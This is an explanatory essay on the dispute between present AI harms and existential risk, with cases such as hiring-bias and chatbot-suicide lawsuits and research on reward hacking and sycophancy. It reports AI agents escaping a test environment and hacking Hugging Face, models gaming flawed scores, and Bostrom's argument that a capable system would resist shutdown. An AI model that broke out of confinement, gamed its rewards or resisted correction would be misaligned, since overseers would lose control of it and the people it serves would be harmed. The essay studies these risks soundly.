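# Is AI risk a future problem or a present responsibility?

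## Background: AI systems, their risks and the dispute over timing

The dispute over the timing of AI risk is about which dangers deserve attention first. Some people point to present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud or injury to users. Others fear what more capable systems may do later. Their concerns are catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm (more than a million deaths, say), and existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people worry about both and disagree only about which should come first. The argument goes back at least to the mid-2010s, and in 2026 it spread from journals and conferences to Congress and television news.

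Most of the dispute now concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as writing prose, producing computer code and interpreting images, whereas older software did one job. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models. Judging who could prevent which harm, and when, requires a rough knowledge of how companies build and release these models.

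### From raw data to product

A model is a huge network of numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts those numbers until the network's output fits a mass of examples, so nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the work into six stages, which overlap in practice.

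The developer's staff and hired data workers first collect text, images and sound from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter the rest. Developers make some safety decisions at this stage, such as whether to leave out material that would teach a model dangerous knowledge or expose private information. The next stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or even hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which the developer may own or rent. The chips run the examples through the network, and the training program corrects the weights when the output is wrong. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a small number of firms can decide to start one.

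Pre-training yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it. They may train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and others less likely. A computer can often calculate the score for mathematics and code, but people rate the answers for most other tasks. The developer's view of a good answer shapes what the model will say and what it will refuse.

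The developer tests the model between rounds of fine-tuning, and stops fine-tuning when the model meets the developer's own specifications. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as usefully helping someone build a weapon. Outside bodies sometimes take part. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1 with any security body outside the United States. Laboratory results do not reliably predict what happens in use, and Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice.

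Developers turn a model into a product by joining it to other software, such as a chat window, web search or a filter that blocks harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5. With enough extra software, the system becomes an agent, which carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer, with little human supervision.

The developer then decides how to release the system. It can keep the system for its own staff, in which case outsiders may know almost nothing about it. It can sell access and keep the weights on its own machines. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. Other firms, usually called deployers, build products on the model and decide, for instance, whether a chatbot will answer an airline's customers or a hospital's patients. After release, the developer watches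 how people use the system and updates it.

At nearly all of these points, the company developing the system has made the decision. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and most such commitments were voluntary. Governments have recently gained a say over release. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that President Trump ordered federal reviews in June 2026 of the most powerful systems before their public release. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for a time at the US government's request, and Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos models that June because of fears that hackers would exploit them. But a review before release comes late in development, so the company still decides what to train and, for the most part, what to run internally.

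### What AI systems already do to people

Criminals use AI-generated text, voices and pictures for scams and blackmail, and people use the same tools to make sexual images of others without their consent. Bengio and colleagues consider such cases well documented but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

Other present harms occur without bad intent. Models state falsehoods fluently, and users tend to believe them. One chatbot cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Legal briefs submitted to courts have cited precedents that a model invented. The stakes are higher in medicine, where one study that the same authors cite found that models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the researchers' questions. Documented medical harms already include misdiagnoses.

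Discrimination is harder to notice. *No need to wait for the future*, a comment by Mittelstadt and Wachter from the Oxford Internet Institute, gave the example of a recruitment program that favours men for computing jobs because most of the computer experts in its data were men. The rejected applicant would probably never learn the reason.

### How AI might cause an existential catastrophe

Accounts of existential risk describe two main routes. One is misuse, in which a person, group or state that wants to do enormous damage uses AI to get skills that were once scarce. Models can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It is hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment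 still holds such people back. An engineered epidemic that killed millions would be a catastrophe in the sense given above, but it would be existential only if it left almost no survivors, or survivors who could never rebuild. A regime could also misuse AI for surveillance, propaganda and war, and might make itself impossible to remove.

The other route is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Small cases are common. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a program that developers trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. They expected it to win races, but points were only an approximate measure of winning, and the program went round in circles collecting them and never finished.

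An AI system that only plays a game does no damage outside it, but the worry about more capable systems is broader. A system that can plan far ahead would find that staying in operation, acquiring resources and gaining control over its surroundings help with almost any aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else, and it treats people as an obstacle because they would try to switch it off. Such a machine need not be malicious or conscious, but it would have to be able to overcome human resistance. This is why so much of the discussion is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Many who expect superintelligence think it would come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and build better successors, which then do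 the research faster still.

According to Bengio and colleagues, this kind of loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they have the opportunity. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some consider extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

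### The dispute from 2014 to 2025

In 1965, before the dispute over timing began, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Most people now encounter this argument in the form Bostrom gave it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). That same year the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, said that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it.

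Many people in the field found this premature. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, reportedly compared it in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who study the social and legal effects of technology, raised a different objection in *Nature* in 2016, arguing that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from the risks of systems already in use. By 2018 the camps were distinct enough that Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, named them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a reconciliation.

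ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the dispute to a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, including Elon Musk. A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that day that its more than 350 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

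Objections came quickly. Mittelstadt and Wachter had already answered the March letter and Hinton's own warnings in May by saying that the danger was here now. In late June the editors of *Nature* took the same side in an editorial, and the AI Now Institute republished part of it in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete in building it, which profits technology firms, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They pointed to autocratic states already using facial recognition to track and oppress people. In July the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), where they described critics who wanted to push the question of existential risk aside, or "into the distant future".

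Governments were at first inclined to heed the warnings. The United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and another followed in Seoul in May 2024. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, policymakers shifted their focus away from existential risk. Brookings welcomed the change that July, arguing that artificial general intelligence still looked remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician, an estimate that has not held up well.

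### The argument in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter that month asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

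Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pre-training at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) distinguished Coxon's argument from the slogan. Coxon's criticism was that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazard carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster, and that private companies should not make this decision alone.

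Coxon's resignation became a public controversy when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The figure was Hubinger's personal estimate, and it covers a different period from Coxon's claim, which was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, four years away. News reports sometimes conflated the two claims. Many also omitted Hubinger's view, which TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) included, that the risk from present models was low. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher,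 agreed with Coxon and wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports a CNN interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei objected to treating the danger as a roll of the dice, because the odds depend on which path companies and governments take. He also said that Coxon had been criticising the industry and not Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's statement that neither company was acting responsibly.

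Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed it and, with Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligence. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued the glimpse of what people inside the laboratories think. But he dismissed extinction by 2030 as fantasy and said that AI was already causing harm. The science writer Philip Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself has imposed the tale of AI destroying humanity on the public.

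In late November, an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's Claude model. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, responded by warning that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams collected the reactions. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger lay with the people who control the technology now.

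## What "near-term" and "long-term" risk can mean

People who argue over whether AI risk belongs to the present or the future usually call the two kinds of risk "near-term" and "long-term". Writers on AI often use these terms to describe something other than time. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared definitions from the literature and found that even a single author might define the two terms by different criteria. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Under these definitions, fraud with cloned voices could be both near-term and long-term, and a problem that today's systems will first cause in three years could be neither.

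### Four dimensions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions of the near-term/long-term distinction. Capabilities concern whether a problem comes from current systems or much more advanced ones. Impacts concern whether the effects on society occur immediately or much later. Certainty is how well people understand a problem and how much they have to speculate about it. Extremity is the scale of the effects; some researchers study effects of every size, while others look for very large ones. Only capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons people give for working on one problem rather than another.

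All four dimensions are matters of degree. AI can improve a great deal without coming close to superintelligence, and an effect can arrive in five or ten years. The dimensions also tend to go together, since anyone looking for very large effects will probably have to accept more speculation. This may be why two labels seemed enough for so long. A biased recruitment program sits at the near end of all four dimensions and Bostrom's paper-clip machine at the far end, so the labels work for these standard examples but not for much of what lies between them.

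One way to repair the labels is to define them by a single dimension, such as capabilities. Seth Baum, who named the presentist and futurist camps, did this, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts his definitions. Near-term AI already exists or is under active development with a clear path to deployment, while long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. These definitions are tidier, but they contain no dates and can overlap. If a company is building human-level AI and has a clear path to it, its system is both near-term and long-term. Much of the dispute in 2026 was about whether anyone had such a path.

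### How Etzioni and Bostrom missed each other

Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the confusion with an exchange from 2016. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, asked colleagues when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that none of the 80 who answered chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded, against Bostrom, that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

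In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom had never said superintelligence was close. Bostrom wrote in his book that an approaching breakthrough is "no part of the argument", and he thought the experts' dates were, if anything, too early. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Etzioni had asked only about timing, but Bostrom had asked researchers about consequences in his own survey, and more than half saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

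So Etzioni was rebutting a claim about when the danger would arrive, but Bostrom's claim was about how large it was. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the danger at that point. Etzioni could reasonably have argued that it was too early, because a danger decades away may be too poorly understood to study usefully, but a survey of arrival dates could not establish this. Some people who expected a late arrival drew the opposite conclusion. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gives a later date for human-level machine intelligence than AI scientists tend to, but argues that research should start anyway because making such systems safe would take several decades.

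### The neglected corner

The two dimensions that concern time can be drawn as a chart, with capabilities on the horizontal axis and the timing of impacts on the vertical axis. Prunkl and Whittlestone place the AI Now Institute in the corner for current systems and immediate impacts. They place Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI near the top, where impacts are long-term, and spread it across both current and advanced systems.

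Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect the long-term effects of systems that already exist. An unjust algorithm, for example, might irreversibly deepen inequality. Applications that use personal data might gradually change what people expect to keep private. Researchers will overlook such effects if they equate "long-term" with superintelligence or study current systems only for the complaints they provoke this year. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not count papers to show this neglect, and they had a stake in the claim because they placed most of their own work in this area. But such a gap is likely if researchers sort themselves under two labels that each combine a type of technology with a time period.

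### Four dates in any risk

The chart shows when harm occurs, but someone deciding what to do about a risk also needs to know when anyone could have prevented that harm. Separating four dates helps. This ordering is a way to sort cases, and none of the works discussed here proposes it.

- The decision date is when somebody makes the choice that causes the harm.
- The evidence date is when signs of danger appear that a careful person could act on.
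- The prevention deadline is the last moment at which anyone can still avert the harm.
- The harm date is when people suffer it.

The decision date and the prevention deadline cannot come after the harm date, but the evidence date can fall anywhere, even years after the harm. People can use the evidence to prevent the harm only if it appears before the prevention deadline. If it appears later, only those who had already acted on argument or general caution could have helped prevent it. The same risk can therefore be past, present and future, with the decision made last year, the evidence arriving now and the harm still to come.

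The dates also differ between people and institutions. A company's staff may see evidence long before outsiders do. A legislature needs years to pass a law, so it runs out of time to act sooner than an engineer who can change a setting in an afternoon.

Etzioni later moved towards questions of this kind. According to the notes in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he proposed warning signs that human-level AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He thought that a machine passing the full Turing test, in which it must convince a questioner that it is human, would come too late to serve as a warning. That is a claim about whether the evidence date falls before the prevention deadline, and people can debate it without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

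### Four hard cases

Four cases that are hard to classify as "near-term" or "long-term" illustrate what the dimensions and the dates are each useful for. The table shows where each case falls on the dimensions.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model rejects people and shapes their careers | Current | From the first rejection to retirement | Bias in such tools is known; its role in one career is hard to prove | Moderate for each person, possibly large in total |
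| A chatbot injures a user because of an earlier design choice | Current | Within about a year | Injuries are on record; their cause is in dispute | Up to death, for individuals |
| A flaw in a training method appears only in a more capable successor | Current method, later model | Unknown | Experiments show it can happen | Depends on what the successor can do |
| A catastrophe comes within ten years | Far beyond today's | Within a decade | Low | Highest |

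Derek Mobley's lawsuit is the best-known example of the hiring case. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, lost an IT job around 2017. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he then sent more than 100 applications to employers that used software from the company Workday, and all were rejected. He began to suspect that software was rejecting him when one rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, and he sued in February 2023. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that the judge has let the case proceed, including a claim that the software screens people out by proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies the claims, saying its customers make the hiring decisions and its tools consider only qualifications. No court has yet ruled that the software discriminated.

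If the claim about gaps is correct, the harm compounds, because each rejection lengthens the gap that counts against the applicant next time. One rejection proves nothing and a pattern emerges only over many applications, so most of these applicants had no evidence of the harm until it was too late to prevent it. The suit's age claim covers people who applied from September 2020 onwards. Winston Cooks LLC's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, gives March 2026 as the deadline for joining, so some would have learned of a possible wrong more than five years after it happened. Much of the loss in pay and pension would still lie ahead, although this is usually classed as a present harm. A person turned away at 40 in 2020 will not reach 65 until 2045.

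The chatbot case resembles a suit that Adam Raine's family brought against OpenAI, although ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a product sold as a companion. Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required its model to refuse to discuss self-harm. It reports that in May 2024 OpenAI changed them to require the model to stay in the conversation but not encourage or enable self-harm. The family's lawyers, in *News Alert* (2025), date that change to 8 May, five days before the launch of the model Raine used and eleven months before his death.

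They add that OpenAI weakened the guidelines again in February 2025, after which the share of Raine's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April. They say in their summary that OpenAI downgraded the ban on encouragement to an instruction to "take care", but Ostrovsky found the ban still in place elsewhere in the document. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blames improper use and says that Raine had described suicidal thoughts going back to the age of 11.

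This too counts as a present harm, but on 8 May 2024 it had not yet happened. An employee who objected to the new guideline that day would have been predicting a harm, as people who warn about later systems do. The lawsuit now depends largely on when evidence of the danger became available. The family accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct, so the family's lawyers must prove that the company knew of the danger and disregarded it. They allege that OpenAI's systems were flagging chats about self-harm in the months between the two changes. If that is right, the evidence came while OpenAI could still have restored the old rule.

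Other plaintiffs have since sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on a single day in October 2026, in addition to more than a dozen private suits. The states' complaints cover suicide, bad medical advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, and they cite the break-in at Hugging Face. The states evidently did not separate the company's conduct into near-term and long-term risks.

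The training flaw is harder to place, because the cause and the harm involve different systems. A developer might adopt a training method that works well on today's model and badly on the next. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes something like this on a small scale. It studies reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, as the boat-racing program did. The researchers built four simulated environments with deliberately flawed scoring and varied how capable the agents were, for instance by enlarging the network or training it longer. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed measure while doing worse at the real task. In some instances, once the agents passed a threshold of capability, their behaviour shifted abruptly and their real performance fell sharply. A developer who had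 tested only the weaker agents would not have seen this drop.

*SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, found less reward hacking in stronger models. It measured reward hacking in coding agents as the gap between their results on tests they could see and their results on hidden ones, and this gap was never zero. The two findings may be compatible. Pan and colleagues kept the flawed score fixed and changed the agent. *SpecBench* compared models on the market, which also differ in how their developers trained them, so it cannot isolate the effect of capability.

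A developer can also miss a flaw by testing for a different one. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately planted bad habits in language models, then trained the models to give consistent answers to reworded or repeated questions. The training generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. A developer who checked only for reward hacking would have thought the method safe to reuse on the next model. Computing costs limited Africa and Mani to one run of each experiment on their largest models, so their results provide little evidence about whether the effect changes as models grow.

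If a flaw appears only in a model's successor, the relevant decision is due now, but when the evidence appears depends on how quickly the developer builds the successor. The deadline for prevention could be the day the developer publishes the successor's weights, or earlier if its own staff have begun to rely on it. Prunkl and Whittlestone's capabilities dimension doesn't clearly classify this problem, since one can assign it to the current model or to its successor.

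A risk can count as "long-term" even if it could arrive within ten years. Evan Hubinger warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, which is a long-term risk by Baum's definitions because it requires AI at or beyond the human level. Yet that decade would end well before the rejected 40-year-old retires. In 2016 the two senses of "long-term", much more advanced AI and a distant date, still coincided. Nobody in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. By 2026 some of the people building the most advanced systems no longer assumed that much more advanced AI was far away. Their forecasts may be wrong, but anyone who calls the danger "long-term" assumes they are wrong without arguing for it.

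The prevention deadline is the more troubling date in this case. If safety work needs several decades, as the two writers believed in 2014, and the catastrophe comes within one decade, it is already too late for that remedy. The remaining options would be to find a faster remedy, delay the dangerous system, or not build it.

### Managing both kinds at once

No one has to choose between the two kinds of risk. In 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction had divided the field, some researchers pointed out that organisations routinely manage such mixtures of risks. A risk manager plots each danger by likelihood and impact, and might rate runaway AI as unlikely but enormous and discrimination as almost certain but smaller. The manager then divides effort in proportion to each danger and checks that the measures do not work against one another. An organisation can tolerate a risk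 for the time being, reduce it, pass it to someone else (an insurer, for example) or stop the activity that causes it. A government could therefore accept that extinction is possible and decide only to monitor the risk.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. In response to the worry about limited resources, it argues that a coordinated approach wastes less on specialisation.

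Critics of extinction warnings can object that the chart is less neutral than it looks. Someone must choose which dangers to include and whose estimates to use, and if public attention is scarce, adding a speculative danger draws attention away from the others. The proposal accepts that these political questions matter but calls for debating them separately from the size of each risk. That seems right, but it will not satisfy anyone who already thinks the warnings are a manoeuvre. The chart also omits dates, and an unlikely disaster that people can prevent only this year may deserve attention before a likelier one that they can still prevent twenty years from now.

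### Why the labels persist

The labels, though flawed, correspond to two real groups of researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within AI safety, the field concerned with controlling advanced systems, or within AI ethics, the field concerned with fairness and accountability. Their keyword sorting was crude, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate more than 3,500 papers and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged from the tensions between the fields. Only 32 attacked the other side. Disengagement is weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on biased medical software has no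 reason to discuss superintelligence. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) had warned that a "fuzzy" split could become self-fulfilling once people believed in it. These counts fit that warning, but they cannot show that the labels caused the separation.

Safety and ethics researchers differ over what they value. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat the alignment of AI with human aims as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose aims the system serves. They also differ over evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, whereas safety papers are mostly about what AI capabilities might lead to. Someone who wants to see documented harm before acting will naturally start with systems already in use.

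They also differ over whom they most want to help. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that some people believe they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and that some put the worst-off in society first. A researcher who puts the worst-off first will probably work on fairness whenever superintelligence is forecast to arrive, even if everyone agrees on the forecast. Concern for people alive today predicts less reliably which side someone takes, because a catastrophe within ten years would mostly kill people who are already alive.

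## Can a danger that lies ahead be known well enough to act on?

A warning about the next ten years is a forecast, and many people who put present harms first doubt that anyone can forecast AI well enough to set priorities. Their objection has three premises.

1. Warnings about later dangers rest on a chain of "ifs". If AI reaches human level, if it goes on to improve itself, if it pursues aims that nobody intended and if nobody can stop it, a catastrophe follows.
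2. Nobody can test such a chain today.
3. Priorities should follow what people can test.

If all three are true, present harms come first, however terrible the later ones would be.

Arithmetic supports the first premise up to a point. The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its links, each judged assuming the earlier ones have held. Four links at 50% each come to about 6%, so a story can be unlikely even if every step sounds reasonable. But 6% is high for a disaster, and separate chains can lead to the same disaster, which raises the total. Some chains are also short. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a model somewhat better than those that already give expert-level laboratory instructions, not superintelligence.

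### Nordmann's "if and then"

The objection is older than the present dispute over AI. Nordmann (2007), a philosopher of science, raised it in *If and Then* against ethicists of nanotechnology, who were then debating whether people would have a right to immortality and who could read whose thoughts through a brain implant. He called this speculative ethics and thought it used up scarce ethical concern on futures that nobody had reason to expect.

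Nordmann's main contribution was to show how a conditional comes to be treated as a fact, which he called "foreshortening the conditional". One of his examples starts from a legitimate sentence: if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounts to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing soon is an accomplice to murder. This version drops the "if", the only part anyone could have checked, and people today are held to obligations based on a remote possibility.

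Nordmann described several ways in which people drop the "if" from a claim about the future. One is to extrapolate a trend. In 2002 paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words at 2 bits a minute, and four years later the rate was 40. The draft minutes of one workshop included a projection from these figures that patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020, which did not happen. Another way is to shift the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured the year 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well turn out false. Nordmann read this as an inference from "we cannot rule it out" to "we must take it seriously", and said the prospect remained incredible.

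He did not reject all forecasts. He wrote that with global warming, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without assuming any breakthrough in science. They had examined the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true.

Nordmann was right that a lack of disproof is not evidence. But his verdict on AI, "incredible", was itself a forecast, and it looks weaker now. In 2026 the median expert on a large panel, described below, gave 2050 as the most likely midpoint for something close to human-level AI, assuming it comes this century. AI would now also pass Nordmann's own test. He wrote that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without judging the scenario, for example by seeing that it underwrites research that somebody is already funding. Companies that say they are trying to build superintelligence meet that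 test. An ethicist can examine their aim as a fact about the present without believing that they will succeed.

### How 81 papers handle time and probability

In *AI going rogue?*, a review of peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) checked whether writers on AI still drop the "if". On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the risk only in passing, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet that covered how the paper defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and which social and material conditions it took into account.

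The reviewers found that calculating dates, thresholds and probabilities was very common. Several papers relied on the same survey, in which researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. One philosopher argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another author put the chance of artificial general intelligence within the next few years at 5%. Other papers described a sudden leap to superintelligence, leaving little time to act, but the reviewers thought these papers were unclear about what signs to look for. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers have an "aura of perceived objectivity", which makes an author seem like an expert and turns a guess into a call for action.

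Their other main finding, which bears more directly on Nordmann's complaint, was that almost none of the papers discussed what the predicted AI would depend on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. These present conditions decide whether the "if" comes true. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity made runaway self-improvement implausible.

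The review reads the papers carefully, but it gives no counts for phrases such as "very widespread", so readers cannot tell whether they mean 30 papers or 70. As Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, it also leaves out the books, blogs and company reports where much of this debate takes place. The search ended just as the first reasoning models were arriving. These models can spend more computation on harder problems and go back to correct a mistaken step. The 81 papers therefore show how academics argued about AI before most of the evidence now being debated existed.

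Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a danger can be large even if the arguments for it are bad.

### Testing a chain link by link

The second premise, that nobody can test the chain, is true only of the chain as a whole, because no one can stage a takeover as an experiment. Researchers can test some links separately. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, for example, made agents more capable and watched them exploit a flawed score.

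Events can also test a link. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it became hard to deny that a system can break rules and leave its test environment in pursuit of a goal. Two sceptics writing in the Breakthrough Journal accept that this happened but think it has an ordinary explanation. They say that training had rewarded undetected cheating, that the agents faced impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its products. If they are right, the break-in is good evidence that training can teach such behaviour, but very little evidence that AI could overpower people trying to stop it.

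The same writers recommend examining the actual path to each disaster. They discuss a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to rule out routes to extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought AI could conceivably do it by secretly making very potent greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly commandeer that much industry could not also build more warheads. People can ask good questions like this only once somebody has spelled out the steps.

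### Lazar's technological horizon

The third premise leaves out harms that arrive before anyone can test for them or soon after. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people especially need to look ahead under four conditions:

- the technology is progressing rapidly;
- the gap between a discovery and its use across society could be short;
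- the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad;
- people have some means of influencing the outcome beforehand.

Lazar thinks AI meets all four but admits that the second is contentious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that research usually takes a long time to become a working product, which would leave time to wait. Lazar replies that a company can add a new model to existing software with a single update. He notes that by 2010 a research advance in predicting which advertisements people click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. The Hugging Face break-in is a stronger objection to waiting, because the agents did harm while they were still being tested, before any release.

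Lazar's example of successful anticipation is research on bias. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities, proposed remedies, and argued against using systems that could not be repaired. Lazar believes that discriminatory software has done less damage than readers of that research might have feared, and he credits the research for this.

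This is plausible but hard to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the researchers had kept quiet. The example is also only partly a forecast. Some of the best-known studies tested products that were already on sale, and Lazar himself says that the researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early". They mostly anticipated the spread of a fault they could already measure. The example therefore supports acting before a harm is widespread more than it supports acting before the dangerous system exists.

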